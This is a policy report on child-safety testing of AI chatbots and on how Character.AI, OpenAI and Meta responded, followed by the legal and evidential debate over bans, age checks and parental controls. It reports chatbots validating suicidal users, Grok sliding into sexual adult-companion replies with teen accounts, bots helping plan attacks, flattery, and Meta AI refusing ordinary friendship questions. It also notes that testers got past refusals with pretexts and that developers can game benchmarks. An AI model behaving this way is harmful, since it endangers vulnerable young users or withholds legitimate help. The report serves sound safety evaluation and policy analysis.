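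For Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* (2026), testers spent more than two months using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, with accounts for ages 13 to 17. Grok scored Unacceptable on seven of the eight principles and High on the eighth, the use of data. Its website did not check ages, and its app accepted any age a user gave. In long conversations, even the companion meant for teenagers began replying in the adult companions' voices, with sexual content.

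Common Sense Media (2026) also applied the method to Google Search, which few people would call a chatbot. It ran more than 2,600 searches from accounts set up for 11- and 15-year-olds. Google's AI features missed clear signs of suicidal thoughts, and some answers recommended an eating-disorder helpline that had closed in 2023. One feature also completed all 180 homework assignments the testers gave it. According to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026), the features failed all five Red Lines.

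### How a rating puts pressure on a company

Common Sense Media can't order a company to change anything, so a bad rating works by leading other people, beginning with parents, to put pressure on the company. The organisation says that more than 150 million people use its reviews and research. On the day it published its Meta AI rating, it launched a petition asking Meta to turn Meta AI off for everyone under 18 or, failing that, to add a switch that lets teenagers or their parents turn it off.

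Schools can act on a rating faster than most families, because an administrator can often block a product for every pupil. Education Week (2026) reported the Grok findings to teachers and school officials, including an example in which Grok disparaged English teachers to a user who had complained about one. Schools can turn off Gemini but not the AI answers in Google Search. Common Sense Media therefore asked Google to turn those answers off by default for minors' accounts and to give schools and families their own controls.

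Campaigners can also press for change through app stores. When Grok received its Unacceptable rating, Apple's store listed the app as 13+ and Google's as "T for Teen." The contradiction is awkward for the stores as well as for xAI, and a higher age rating would let parents' existing phone settings block the app. ParentsTogether asked Character.AI to raise its store rating to 18+.

The groups also plan their work with the press and lawmakers in mind. CCDH gave its conversations to the Associated Press. Common Sense Media announced its ratings of companions alongside its support for bills in California and New York, and Torney testified to the Senate less than three weeks after the Meta AI assessment. He told senators that researchers had shared their findings with Meta two business days before publication but had heard only from its crisis-communications staff. Other companies, he said, usually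 sent product-safety staff. He also said that testers still got harmful replies the Friday before he testified, after Meta had claimed to have fixed the problems.

Such advance notice could also help parents who bring a failure-to-warn claim, because a company that has received a detailed list of its chatbot's failures will find it harder to argue that it did not know about them.

### The crash-test institute and its funders

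In May 2026 Common Sense Media moved this work into a new body, the Youth AI Safety Institute. Common Sense Media (2026) modelled it on the independent crash tests that let buyers see which cars are safe and push manufacturers to compete on safety. The institute tests products, publishes the results, and plans to release open-source tests that developers can run on their own models. Its initial budget is $20 million a year, according to a CNN report carried by television station KEYT.

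Part of that money comes from the industry, through Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest. Other funders include the Walton Family Foundation and several wealthy financiers. The institute says it has sole control over its standards and results, and it bars current employees of its funders from its advisory board. Those rules make direct interference harder, but the institute still has an interest in keeping its donors. Common Sense Media is also tied to OpenAI through their joint ballot measure in California.

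The institute has criticised at least one funder's product, stating on its Common Sense Media website that ChatGPT's teen mode doesn't live up to OpenAI's safety promises. But the harshest ratings have gone to products from Meta, xAI, Google and AI companion companies, none of which was among the industry funders named at the launch. This pattern is poor evidence of bias, because most of those ratings came before the institute existed and outside tests have produced a similar ranking. It is still a good reason to want tests by people who aren't paid by any AI company.

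Car crash testing is an imperfect model for testing chatbots. Tech Policy Press' *We Make Sure Kids' Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?* cites the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash ratings have guided American car buyers for decades. Insurers fund the institute and save money when cars are safer, whereas AI developers have a more mixed interest in what a child-safety test finds. Crash raters also generally test cars that are already on sale, and they can't stop anyone from selling a bad one. A required test before release would be closer to the rules for medicines, and only a government could impose it.

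### The same crisis on six products

One outside test comes from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, and FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) used one language model to play six people in a suicidal crisis, including a teenage boy and a teenage girl. Each persona appeared at two stages, one with suicidal thoughts but no plan and one with explicit planning. The researchers ran ten 20-turn conversations for each persona and stage on each of eight chatbots, including three Character.AI characters, for a total of 960 conversations.

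A second model then checked each reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as validating a harmful belief or discouraging contact with other people, and could give one reply several marks. Character.AI's characters received five or more marks in 85% to 93% of conversations, depending on the character. The share was 83% for Grok, 77% for Replika, 36% for Gemini, 17% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for Claude. Even Claude received at least one mark in 47% of its conversations.

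These results match the campaigners' main finding that companion apps and Grok handle a vulnerable user much worse than the better general-purpose chatbots do. In a separate test by CCDH and CNN, researchers posing as 13-year-old boys asked ten chatbots for help planning violent attacks. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that eight were willing to help and that only Claude reliably discouraged the user. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* also found large differences between developers, though the average model failed nearly half of the child-safety scenarios.

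Comparisons between products are probably the most useful evidence the testers have produced. Even if the prompts are unusually provocative, every chatbot receives the same ones, so when one handles them well, its rivals could do better. CCDH draws this conclusion from Claude's refusals.

Some evidence also supports Torney's warning about long conversations. In a test that was not specific to children, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) found that safeguards on therapy chatbots weakened over time, until two characters supported a user in coming off antidepressants.

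The Singapore results show why a sensible test has to examine what a chatbot does after it notices a crisis. Grok's replies fully matched the seriousness of the user's crisis in 100% of conversations at the first stage and 70% at the second, yet it was among the most harmful products. GPT-5.5 scored 98% and 100%. Claude fell from 100% to 77%, although it gave the fewest harmful replies overall. If an assessor applied something like Common Sense Media's 95% threshold to this measure alone, GPT-5.5 would pass and Claude would fail.

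Liao and colleagues used an OpenAI model as their judge, which might favour OpenAI's products. Six experts reviewed the definitions it applied. The personas used Singaporean English and other local languages, which may have affected some chatbots more than others. The researchers gathered their data in mid-2026, after Character.AI had closed open-ended chat to under-18s, so the results for its characters show what an adult, or a teenager who had got past the age limit, would encounter.

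### What a failure count leaves out

Most of these testers were looking for failures. ParentsTogether set aside the less forthcoming characters, and CCDH pressed on after refusals. This is reasonable in a safety test, just as it is reasonable to crash-test a car regardless of how often drivers hit walls. But testers should behave as a real teenager might, so Common Sense Media's testers avoided sophisticated tricks on Grok. Claiming that a question is for a school presentation also takes no technical skill. The tests are therefore good evidence that a troubled and fairly persistent teenager could get a dangerous reply.

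They are poor evidence of how often that happens. If one teenage conversation in a thousand touched on such a subject and the chatbot answered half of those harmfully, the failure rate would be one conversation in 2,000, not one in two. Even that low rate would not justify ignoring the problem, because a service with a million teenage conversations a day would produce 500 harmful ones. Only the companies hold the records needed to calculate the real figure. CCDH wants the law to make them publish data on harmful prompts and on how well their safeguards perform, which would help outsiders estimate it.

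The testers also recorded chatbots' replies to invented children, so they could not measure harm to real ones. A real child might close the app, laugh at a bad answer, call a friend or feel better after a good conversation. Common Sense Media wants chatbots to stop offering teenagers emotional support altogether, but none of these tests compared teenagers who had emotional support from chatbots with similar teenagers who did not.

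Results also go out of date quickly. CCDH's August 2025 figures concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI was already replacing that month. xAI restricted Grok's editing of photographs of real people a week before Common Sense Media finished its assessment, so the testers had to check again, and they found they could still produce revealing images fairly easily. A company can fairly complain about an old rating of a product it has since fixed, but the repeated tests of Meta AI and Grok suggest that outsiders should verify the fix.

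Pre-release testing is harder for chatbots than for cars because a chatbot's maker can alter it at any time, whereas a car model stays much the same after it leaves the factory. Character.AI's users were also constantly adding new characters. When ParentsTogether's researchers published one, it became available immediately, with no sign of a safety review. Regulators would have to decide which changes require a new test. Automated conversations like those in the Singapore study would make frequent retesting affordable, but a developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them. Common Sense Media itself concedes that a company can raise its benchmark score without removing the underlying harm. An examiner would need to keep some questions secret and change them often.

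## The companies' case and what they changed

OpenAI and Meta agree that teenagers need more protection than adults, but they argue for giving teenagers a safer version of their chatbots rather than keeping them off chatbots altogether. Character.AI took the same view until October 2025, when it stopped offering minors its main feature.

### The argument for a teen version

OpenAI begins its case with schoolwork. Its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) argues that AI can help students who have nobody at home to explain a homework problem, and quotes a high-school maths teacher in Miami who agrees. It also describes teenagers who have built things with AI. Three students in Virginia developed a system that uses Wi-Fi signals to find people trapped under rubble. Crystal Yang, in Texas, used ChatGPT to help create audio games for blind students, which now have 200,000 users.

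OpenAI picked these examples, and few teenagers build search-and-rescue systems. The homework argument applies to many more teenagers, and even Common Sense Media largely accepts it. It disagrees with OpenAI mainly about emotional support. OpenAI expects some teenagers to turn to ChatGPT in hard moments anyway, and would rather have it respond, encourage them to seek support offline and, in the most serious cases, alert a parent.

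The companies also warn that restricting one product sends teenagers to another. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) makes this argument about social media and urges TikTok and YouTube to adopt the limits that Meta has accepted. Meta gives no data for this, and it has an interest in seeing its rivals restricted too. Among chatbot companies, the argument helps OpenAI much more than Character.AI, because GPT-5.5 gave far fewer harmful replies in the Singapore tests than Grok or Character.AI's characters. A teenager who left ChatGPT for one of those would probably be worse off, while one who moved the other way would probably be better off.

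A teen version can work only if the company can tell which users are teenagers and make the chatbot behave differently with them. Companies have long experience of filtering sexual or violent content. Emotional attachment is harder to prevent, because a chatbot can encourage it without writing anything that a filter would catch. OpenAI addresses attachment through rules for how ChatGPT behaves with under-18s, which forbid it from using romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence or implying that it has feelings.

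Character.AI came to doubt that controls on content were enough. In a statement announcing its ban, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), it said regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". OpenAI's rules would also have suited Character.AI poorly, because characters in a story need feelings to be convincing, whereas ChatGPT can still explain algebra without pretending to have any.

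Separating teenagers from adults also helps the companies commercially. In autumn 2025 OpenAI said it planned to let adults generate erotic content, which it could hardly do responsibly without a way to identify minors.

### Character.AI: from a teen model to a ban

Character.AI first tried to make chat safer for minors. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* notes that on the day Megan Garcia's lawsuit became public in October 2024, the company introduced changes meant to block sexual conversations with minors. That December it announced a separate language model for under-18s, tuned to reply more cautiously, particularly on romantic subjects. Additional software screened both the user's messages and the characters' replies. The company also stopped minors from rewriting a character's replies, which users could do to steer a conversation past the filters.

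In March 2025, Character.AI added a weekly email for parents that listed a teenager's average daily time on the service, the characters the teenager talked to most and the time spent with each. Only parents whose email address the teenager had supplied received it. The email left out what was written in the chats, so it would not show a parent that a child had told a character about suicidal thoughts.

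Character.AI abandoned this approach on 29 October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that under-18s would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, the company would limit them to two hours of chat a day and lower the limit as the deadline approached. Karandeep Anand, the chief executive, told CNBC that he hoped the decision "raises the bar for everybody else."

According to SiliconANGLE, the ban affected about 10% of the service's 20 million users, or some two million people. Pew's survey from that autumn implies that American teenagers alone accounted for nearly that many users, so the company's figure may have missed minors who registered as adults.

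To find those users, Character.AI built its own age-assurance model. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reports that the model estimated age partly from the kinds of characters a person chose to talk to. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* reports that the company combined it with outside tools such as Persona, an identity-checking service. Until the deadline, users whom the software flagged as minors got the existing teen version, according to Newser's *Chatbot's 'Very, Very Bold' Move* (2025). A 16-year-old who had claimed to be 20 could therefore lose the adult version first and open-ended chat a few weeks later.

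Minors could still generate images, within safety limits, and read their old chats. The company also promised them ways to make videos, stories and streams with its characters. In November it launched Stories, interactive fiction in which the user picks characters and a genre, then makes choices as the plot develops. Teenagers can include a favourite character in a story, but they cannot talk freely with it about their own lives.

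The change also applies in Australia, where the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online-safety regulator, tells families that under-18s can no longer have open-ended chats with the service's characters.

### The bankruptcy and the sale of users' data

Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, less than a year after the ban took effect. In an American bankruptcy, a company can auction its business to pay creditors if a judge approves the sale. Character.AI's business included a very large store of private conversations, many of them with teenagers.

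TechSpot reported in November 2026 that 42 state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. Bankruptcy law gives such objections some support. If a bankrupt company's privacy policy forbids it to pass on personal information, a sale of that information must either comply with the policy or go through a review that involves an independent privacy ombudsman.

In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million. Announcing the result, Character.AI said that the service would keep running and that user data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. The sale still needs the court's approval.

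That exclusion protects only the minors Character.AI can identify. If a 15-year-old told the service he was 25 and its software didn't notice, his chats could go to the buyer along with the adults' chats. A rule based on a user's age at the time of the sale would also not cover people who used the service as children and have since turned 18, though their old conversations are as sensitive as any current teenager's.

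The sale also makes the future of the ban uncertain. Ending open-ended chat for minors was company policy, which a new owner can usually change. State law would only partly restrain the buyer. California's SB 243, for example, requires companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors to take a break at least every three hours, but it doesn't bar those users from chatting. Character.AI's confidential settlements with families might set stricter limits.

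### OpenAI: from parental controls to ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI announced parental controls after the Raines sued. It released them on 29 September 2025, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen's Death* (2025) reports. A parent invites a teenager to link their accounts, and the controls take effect if the teenager accepts. According to PhoneArena, linking automatically restricts role play and reduces graphic content, extreme beauty ideals and viral challenges. The parent can also set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT and turn off features such as voice mode and memory. The teenager can unlink the accounts, but OpenAI then tells the parent.

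Parents can't read their teenagers' conversations. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* says that the company may notify parents in limited situations and shares only what they need to support the teenager. When software detects signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team of specially trained people reviews the case. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out.

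This arrangement is a compromise between safety and privacy. Human review should prevent some false alarms, but the delay it adds could matter in an emergency. Keeping ordinary conversations private may make teenagers more willing to link their accounts. Under the new system, flags like those the Raines describe could lead someone who knows the child to help, but only if the family has linked accounts.

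OpenAI also wanted to protect teenagers whose parents had not set anything up. On 16 September 2025, the day of the Senate hearing, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was building software to predict users' ages and would put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom. OpenAI began rolling out the software in January 2026. It considers the age a user has given and patterns in the account, such as how long the account has existed and what times of day the user is active. If it estimates that the user is under 18, ChatGPT applies extra restrictions. Adults mistaken for teenagers can remove the restrictions by verifying their age, as MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) notes.

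OpenAI uses age prediction to decide which users get the teen rules. It sets out those rules in the Model Spec, a public document describing how it wants its models to behave. In December 2025 the company added principles for users under 18, which include putting safety first and encouraging support from people offline. Another principle, to "treat teens like teens", means that ChatGPT should neither talk down to teenagers nor treat them as adults. The rules on relationships already blocked romantic and sexual role play, and OpenAI later extended them to cover emotional dependence and claims to be conscious.

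A model may not always follow the company's written rules, so OpenAI has to test for the behaviour it has forbidden. In October 2025 it said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests it runs on new models before release. By this it meant attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It has since begun publishing tests of how its models treat under-18s in its system cards, which report a model's safety results. The subjects OpenAI lists for these tests include self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content, but not emotional reliance, which is central to the campaigners' objection to companion chatbots. OpenAI may test for it in users generally, but a result for all users could hide a worse one for teenagers.

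OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which combines most of these measures, on 18 August 2026. It automatically enrols anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whom its software estimates to be under 18. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*, OpenAI expected to finish the global rollout within about two weeks, though MacRumors gives 8 September as the date for full availability in Australia.

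Many of the new features are for schoolwork. Study Mode, which OpenAI already offered, asks guiding questions instead of simply giving an answer. A teenager or parent can now schedule hours when it is on by default. If ChatGPT detects that a student is trying to skip the work on an assignment, it can suggest Study Mode. OpenAI says its early evaluation of such tools showed promising gains in student performance, but the announcement gives no figures.

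Other features respond more directly to the campaign. ChatGPT for Teens reminds users to take breaks, regularly identifies itself as AI, and warns users before they upload private or sensitive images. OpenAI also extended its alerts for parents to some situations involving eating disorders. The alerts and the quiet hours parents can set still require a linked account. Teenagers whose parents don't know about the controls now get safer replies by default, but their parents won't receive alerts.

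### Meta: the leaked guidelines and the AI characters

On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported on internal Meta standards, more than 200 pages long, that staff and contractors used to decide which replies were acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. The standards permitted chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and to describe a child as attractive, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Reuters reported that Meta's legal, public-policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards.

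Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but said the passages about children were mistakes that contradicted its policies, and that it had removed them. The passages were worked examples of what a chatbot could say to a child, so someone had considered the question and written the wrong answer, even if senior reviewers missed it in a long document. That made the leak more damaging than a bad test result, which a company can blame on an unpredictable model.

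Two weeks later Meta announced interim rules. It said it was training its chatbots to direct teenagers to expert help instead of discussing self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with them, and to avoid potentially inappropriate romantic conversations. This approach is more restrictive than OpenAI's and reduces the risk of a dangerous reply, but it gives less of a response to a teenager who has just confided in a chatbot. Meta also limited teenagers to AI characters intended for education and creativity, which cut off their access to sexualised characters that other users had made.

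In October 2025 Meta promised to let parents turn off their teenagers' private chats with the remaining AI characters, block particular characters, and see the general topics their teenagers discussed with Meta's AI. In January 2026, before it had delivered the controls for characters, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to all AI characters until a new version was ready. The suspension covers users who give a teenager's birthday and those who claim to be adults but whom Meta's age prediction identifies as teenagers.

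It does not cover the general assistant, Meta AI. The October plan also did not let parents switch the assistant off, because Meta wanted teenagers to keep its educational benefits. Despite Common Sense Media's petition, Meta has kept the assistant open to teenagers and added safeguards, including the July 2026 alerts to supervising parents.

### Meta's settlement with the states

Meta made its largest legal concession in a dispute over social media. State attorneys general had accused it of designing Instagram and Facebook to encourage compulsive use by children and of misleading the public about the risks. The California Attorney General says the trial began in federal court on 18 August 2026. Eight days later the two sides announced a settlement, and a judge quickly approved it.

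Reports of the value of Meta's agreement with the states differ because some include Texas. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) gives up to $17.1 billion for 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, plus more than $1 billion for Texas in a separate agreement. Meta will pay the money over ten years. About 30% of it depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age assurance, and making matching payments. The states therefore have a financial reason to press Meta's rivals for similar terms.

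Instagram and Facebook must by default limit users under 18 to a combined two hours a day, and a teenager can lift the limit only with a parent's permission. The apps also block most features between midnight and 6 a.m. and mute most notifications during school hours. Meta must improve how it finds children under 13 and teenagers who have claimed to be adults. Most of the terms last ten years, and an independent auditor will check Meta's compliance for the first five.

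None of the protections in Meta's summary is specific to chatbots. The time limit and night-time block may have little effect on chatbot use. Both exempt direct messages so that teenagers can stay in touch with friends and family, and Instagram users often talk to its chatbots through the same inbox. It is unclear from the summary whether the exemption covers chatbot conversations. The improved age assurance could be more useful, because Meta needs to know who is a teenager to enforce its own limits on AI characters.

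Gioino (2026) reports in *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* that Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, was disappointed that the deal lacked the "direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors" he had won in court. Torrez called the omission a weakness. Fairplay complained more broadly that the settlement relied too much on tools for parents and too little on restricting harmful features.

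The states may still pursue Meta over its chatbots after the settlement. PPC Land reports that the settlement preserves claims from state investigations listed in a letter that Colorado's attorney general wrote the day before the court entered the judgment. The letter is not attached to the judgment, so it is unclear whether those investigations concern chatbots. Personal-injury suits by families and suits by school districts also continue.

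### The New Mexico order

New Mexico had sued Meta separately. *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), from the state's First Judicial District Court, describes a trial in two phases. In March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer-protection law and set the maximum penalty for each, a total of $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the state's claim that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms a whole community. On 6 August he ruled for the state and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and change its products.

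Most of the evidence was about social media, but the judge also found that harmful engagement extended to sexualised use of Meta's chatbots. He cited Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, who testified that adults and adolescents could misuse the chatbots in this way and explained the dangers to minors. The resulting chatbot restrictions include the ban on romantic and sexualised conversations that Torrez wanted other states to secure.

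The rest of the order is in some ways more lenient than the settlement. It limits under-18s to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, while the settlement limits them to two hours a day. Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, report that Biedscheid also left autoplay and infinite scroll alone, because a rule for Meta but not its competitors would put it at a disadvantage. Meta made a similar argument about TikTok and YouTube.

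The order will last five years, according to Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones. It protects only children in New Mexico and sets no deadline for the changes. Meta, which had earlier threatened to withdraw its apps from the state, has said it will appeal. If the chatbot ban survives, Meta may find it simpler to apply the same rule nationwide than to work out which teenagers are in New Mexico, but the order doesn't require that.

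### Voluntary and binding changes

Nearly all the changes to the chatbots themselves are voluntary, so the companies can reverse them without a court's permission. But if they weakened a protection and kept advertising it, they could face suits like those the eight states brought against OpenAI. In the table, "access" means whether or for how long a minor can use a product, "content" means what it may say or show, and "parents' knowledge" means what a parent can find out.

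| Date | Change | What it affects | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Character.AI** | | | |
| October 2024 | Measures to block sexual conversations with minors | Content | Voluntary |
| December 2024 | Separate model for under-18s | Content | Voluntary |
| March 2025 | Weekly email to parents | Parents' knowledge | Voluntary |
| October 2025 | Two-hour daily limit on open-ended chat, then falling | Access | Voluntary |
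| November 2025 | No open-ended chat for under-18s, enforced by age assurance | Access | Voluntary |
| December 2026 | Minors' accounts and data left out of the sale | None of these; protects privacy | Awaiting court approval |
| **OpenAI** | | | |
| September 2025 | Parental controls, with quiet hours and distress alerts | Access, content and parents' knowledge | Voluntary |
| October 2025 | Promise to test new models for emotional reliance | Content, indirectly | Voluntary |
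| December 2025 | Principles for under-18s in the Model Spec | Content | Voluntary |
| January 2026 | Age prediction | Content | Voluntary |
| August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens, with new eating-disorder alerts | Content and parents' knowledge | Voluntary |
| **Meta** | | | |
| August 2025 | Removal of the guidelines on romantic talk with children | Content | Voluntary |
| August 2025 | Interim rules on sensitive subjects and AI characters | Access and content | Voluntary |
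| October 2025 | Promise of parental controls for AI characters | Access and parents' knowledge | Voluntary |
| January 2026 | Suspension of teenagers' access to AI characters | Access | Voluntary |
| July 2026 | Alerts about suicide and self-harm conversations with Meta AI | Parents' knowledge | Voluntary |
| August 2026 | New Mexico order, including chatbot restrictions | Access and content | Binding in New Mexico for five years, subject to appeal |
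| August 2026 | Multistate settlement on Instagram and Facebook, with no chatbot-specific protections in Meta's summary | Access, content and parents' knowledge | Binding in participating states, mostly for ten years |

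## The case against bans and age checks

Character.AI could close open-ended chat to minors because a company may generally choose its customers. A law ordering it to do so would have to satisfy the First Amendment, which restricts only governments. Members of Congress have proposed several such laws. The best known, the GUARD Act, would bar under-18s from AI companions and make chatbot companies verify every user's age. Senator Josh Hawley introduced it in October 2025, the month after his hearing with the parents, and a Senate committee approved it unanimously in April 2026.

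The bill's opponents include civil-liberties groups and libertarian think tanks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, agrees that some chatbots have treated young users dangerously and that the concerns behind the bill are serious. But it argues that the bill would take privacy and useful tools from a great many people while doing little about the harms that prompted it.

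### The privacy cost

A company can't exclude minors without finding out who is an adult, so an age limit usually means an age check for everyone. EFF made this argument to the Senate Commerce Committee in *Concerns with the SCREEN Act, KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). Unlike a bouncer who reads an ID card and hands it back, an online checking service may keep the information, and thieves may then steal it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points to an October 2025 breach at a company that checked ages for the chat platform Discord. The breach exposed the IDs of 70,000 users.

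Age checks are a more serious concern for chatbots because people tell them about illnesses, debts and marriages that they might not discuss with a friend. An adult who has to show a passport first may decide not to ask about these things. Ashkhen Kazaryan, a lawyer at The Future of Free Speech whom Brown quotes, says the GUARD Act would burden the rights of "every adult, not just minors".

How much privacy people lose depends on how a service checks age. OpenAI's age prediction doesn't require a document from most users. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, considers such estimates more private than ID checks. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, it cites a 99.3% success rate with 13- to 17-year-olds for Yoti, a service that estimates age from faces. That figure doesn't cover adults, who must prove their age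 if software mistakes them for teenagers. If a service with 100 million adult users misjudged 1% of them, a million people would have to prove their age.

ITIF would rather build the check into the device. A parent setting up a child's phone could switch on a "child flag", and apps with age-restricted content would have to look for it and block the child. Nobody would need to show ID, and a parent would set the flag only once per device. But the flag would protect only children whose parents switch it on, and a teenager could still borrow an unflagged laptop.

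### A teenager's right to ask

The Supreme Court has held that minors have substantial First Amendment rights, including a right to receive information. EFF notes that a 17-year-old doesn't need a parent's permission to borrow a library book or type a question into Google, and sees no reason to require it to ask a chatbot the same question.

It also objected to the GUARD Act's original definition of a companion, which covered any chatbot that gave human-like replies and was designed to encourage or facilitate "interpersonal or emotional interaction". A homework helper that says "good question" might qualify. With fines of up to $100,000 per violation, a cautious company would block teenagers rather than dispute the definition. Congress later narrowed the bill. EFF's *Congress Narrowed The GUARD Act, But Serious Problems Remain* (2026) acknowledges the improvement but still objects to the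 bill on speech, privacy and security grounds.

The worry about overblocking is reasonable, because companies already overblock without such penalties. Common Sense Media found that Meta AI refused ordinary questions about friendship. The Kids Online Safety Act would give online services a duty to protect minors from listed harms, and EFF expects it to cause similar overblocking on forums where people help one another recover from addiction or eating disorders.

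Another dispute is over what parents may read. The CHATBOT Act, from Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, would require companies to offer parents of teenagers an account with a full record of their child's conversations. EFF warns that this record would attract hackers and people looking for evidence in lawsuits. ITIF adds that some teenagers ask chatbots about their sexuality or health because they don't feel safe asking at home.

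These objections conflict with Megan Garcia's request that Congress guarantee parents access to their children's data. But a law could give bereaved parents like her their child's records without letting every parent read a living 17-year-old's chats.

### Rules borrowed from social media

By August 2026, ITIF had counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots. It argues that legislators are reusing policies written for social media that were already flawed there and fit chatbots even less well.

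A daily time limit treats an hour of algebra the same as an hour of romantic role play, though campaigners object only to the role play. Similarly, a broadly worded bill meant to prevent emotional attachment may also cover a shop's customer-service bot, which few people are likely to become attached to. ITIF praises a revised bill from Senators Jon Husted and Andy Kim, the CHAT Act 2.0, for sorting chatbots into tiers.

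ITIF also rejects comparisons with tobacco. Every brand of cigarette is harmful, but chatbots differ greatly, as the Singapore tests confirmed. Differences that large are a good reason to set a standard that only some products would meet.

The distinction between companions and general-purpose chatbots is less helpful than ITIF suggests, because Adam Raine confided in a general-purpose one. Campaigners also have reason to distrust exemptions, because *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to word state safety rules so that some of their key products are exempt. A narrow definition that exempts a homework tool can also exempt a company's most popular chatbot.

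ITIF's defence of sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of flattering and agreeing with its user, is weaker still. ITIF cites a study in *Science* which found that people prefer sycophantic models even when the models give bad advice. That preference is much of what worries the parents, because a lonely teenager may enjoy constant agreement and be worse off for it.

ITIF still supports some regulation, and it largely agrees with the parents on two measures. It backs laws that require chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services, and it wants Congress to require companion chatbots in roles such as teacher or therapist to report abuse, as people in those jobs must.

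### What the experiments show

ITIF urges lawmakers not to react to "moral panic". Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt used the same phrase in June 2026 about a court ruling on social media, complaining that the judges had recited horror stories and ignored evidence that most children were fine. Calling something a moral panic means claiming that public alarm exceeds the harm. Whether that is true of chatbots depends on how young users as a whole fare, which the lawsuits and product tests can't establish.

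*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few large experiments on the effects of chatbot use. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults, whose average age was about 40, to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

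By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The study had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for their starting scores. This finding best supports the campaigners, but the researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, so someone whose month went badly may have talked to ChatGPT more as a result.

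The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are stronger evidence, and they are mixed. People assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. People who heard the expressive voice were less dependent than those who used text, which is some evidence against the parents' argument that a human manner makes users attached. However, the analysis adjusted for time spent, and people used the expressive voice about 40% longer than text. If an appealing voice does harm by keeping people talking, the adjustment would hide some of that harm.

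The study provides little evidence about the teenagers at the centre of the campaign. Participants averaged just over five minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 28, whereas Character.AI's first limit for teenagers was two hours a day. Most participants had never used a companion chatbot, and those who had were more likely to become dependent. Older participants were also more likely to become dependent, but this trend among adults may not hold for 14-year-olds. Four of the eleven authors worked for OpenAI, which had an interest in the result, though the paper includes several findings unfavourable to the company's product.

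Evidence of benefit has similar gaps. Fang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness in the short term and may have helped prevent suicides. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) notes that even simple voice assistants can help autistic adolescents. ITIF points out that chatbots are available at any hour, including in places with too few therapists. Many teenagers would probably say that a chatbot had helped them, and they may be right, but they can't know whether a friend would have helped more or whether relying on the chatbot will make friends harder to find.

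A better study would offer some teenagers, chosen at random, a safer chatbot or help cutting down on chatbot use, and follow all the participants for a year or more. It would also need to look separately at those who were already lonely or depressed, since a small average benefit could hide serious harm to a few.

### A million conversations about suicide

OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million people a week write to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts or plans. This number is alarming, but it includes people of all ages and doesn't measure how many of them the chatbot harmed.

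Knox and colleagues define a companion as harmful if it leaves people worse off than they would have been without it or with a more responsibly designed one. Suppose that 1,000 people in crisis confide in a chatbot, and that ten of them would have attempted suicide if it had never existed. The chatbot has done harm on balance if twelve attempt suicide after using it, and has helped if only eight do. A count like OpenAI's would be 1,000 in both cases, and would miss a teenager who never mentions suicide but gradually stops seeing his friends.

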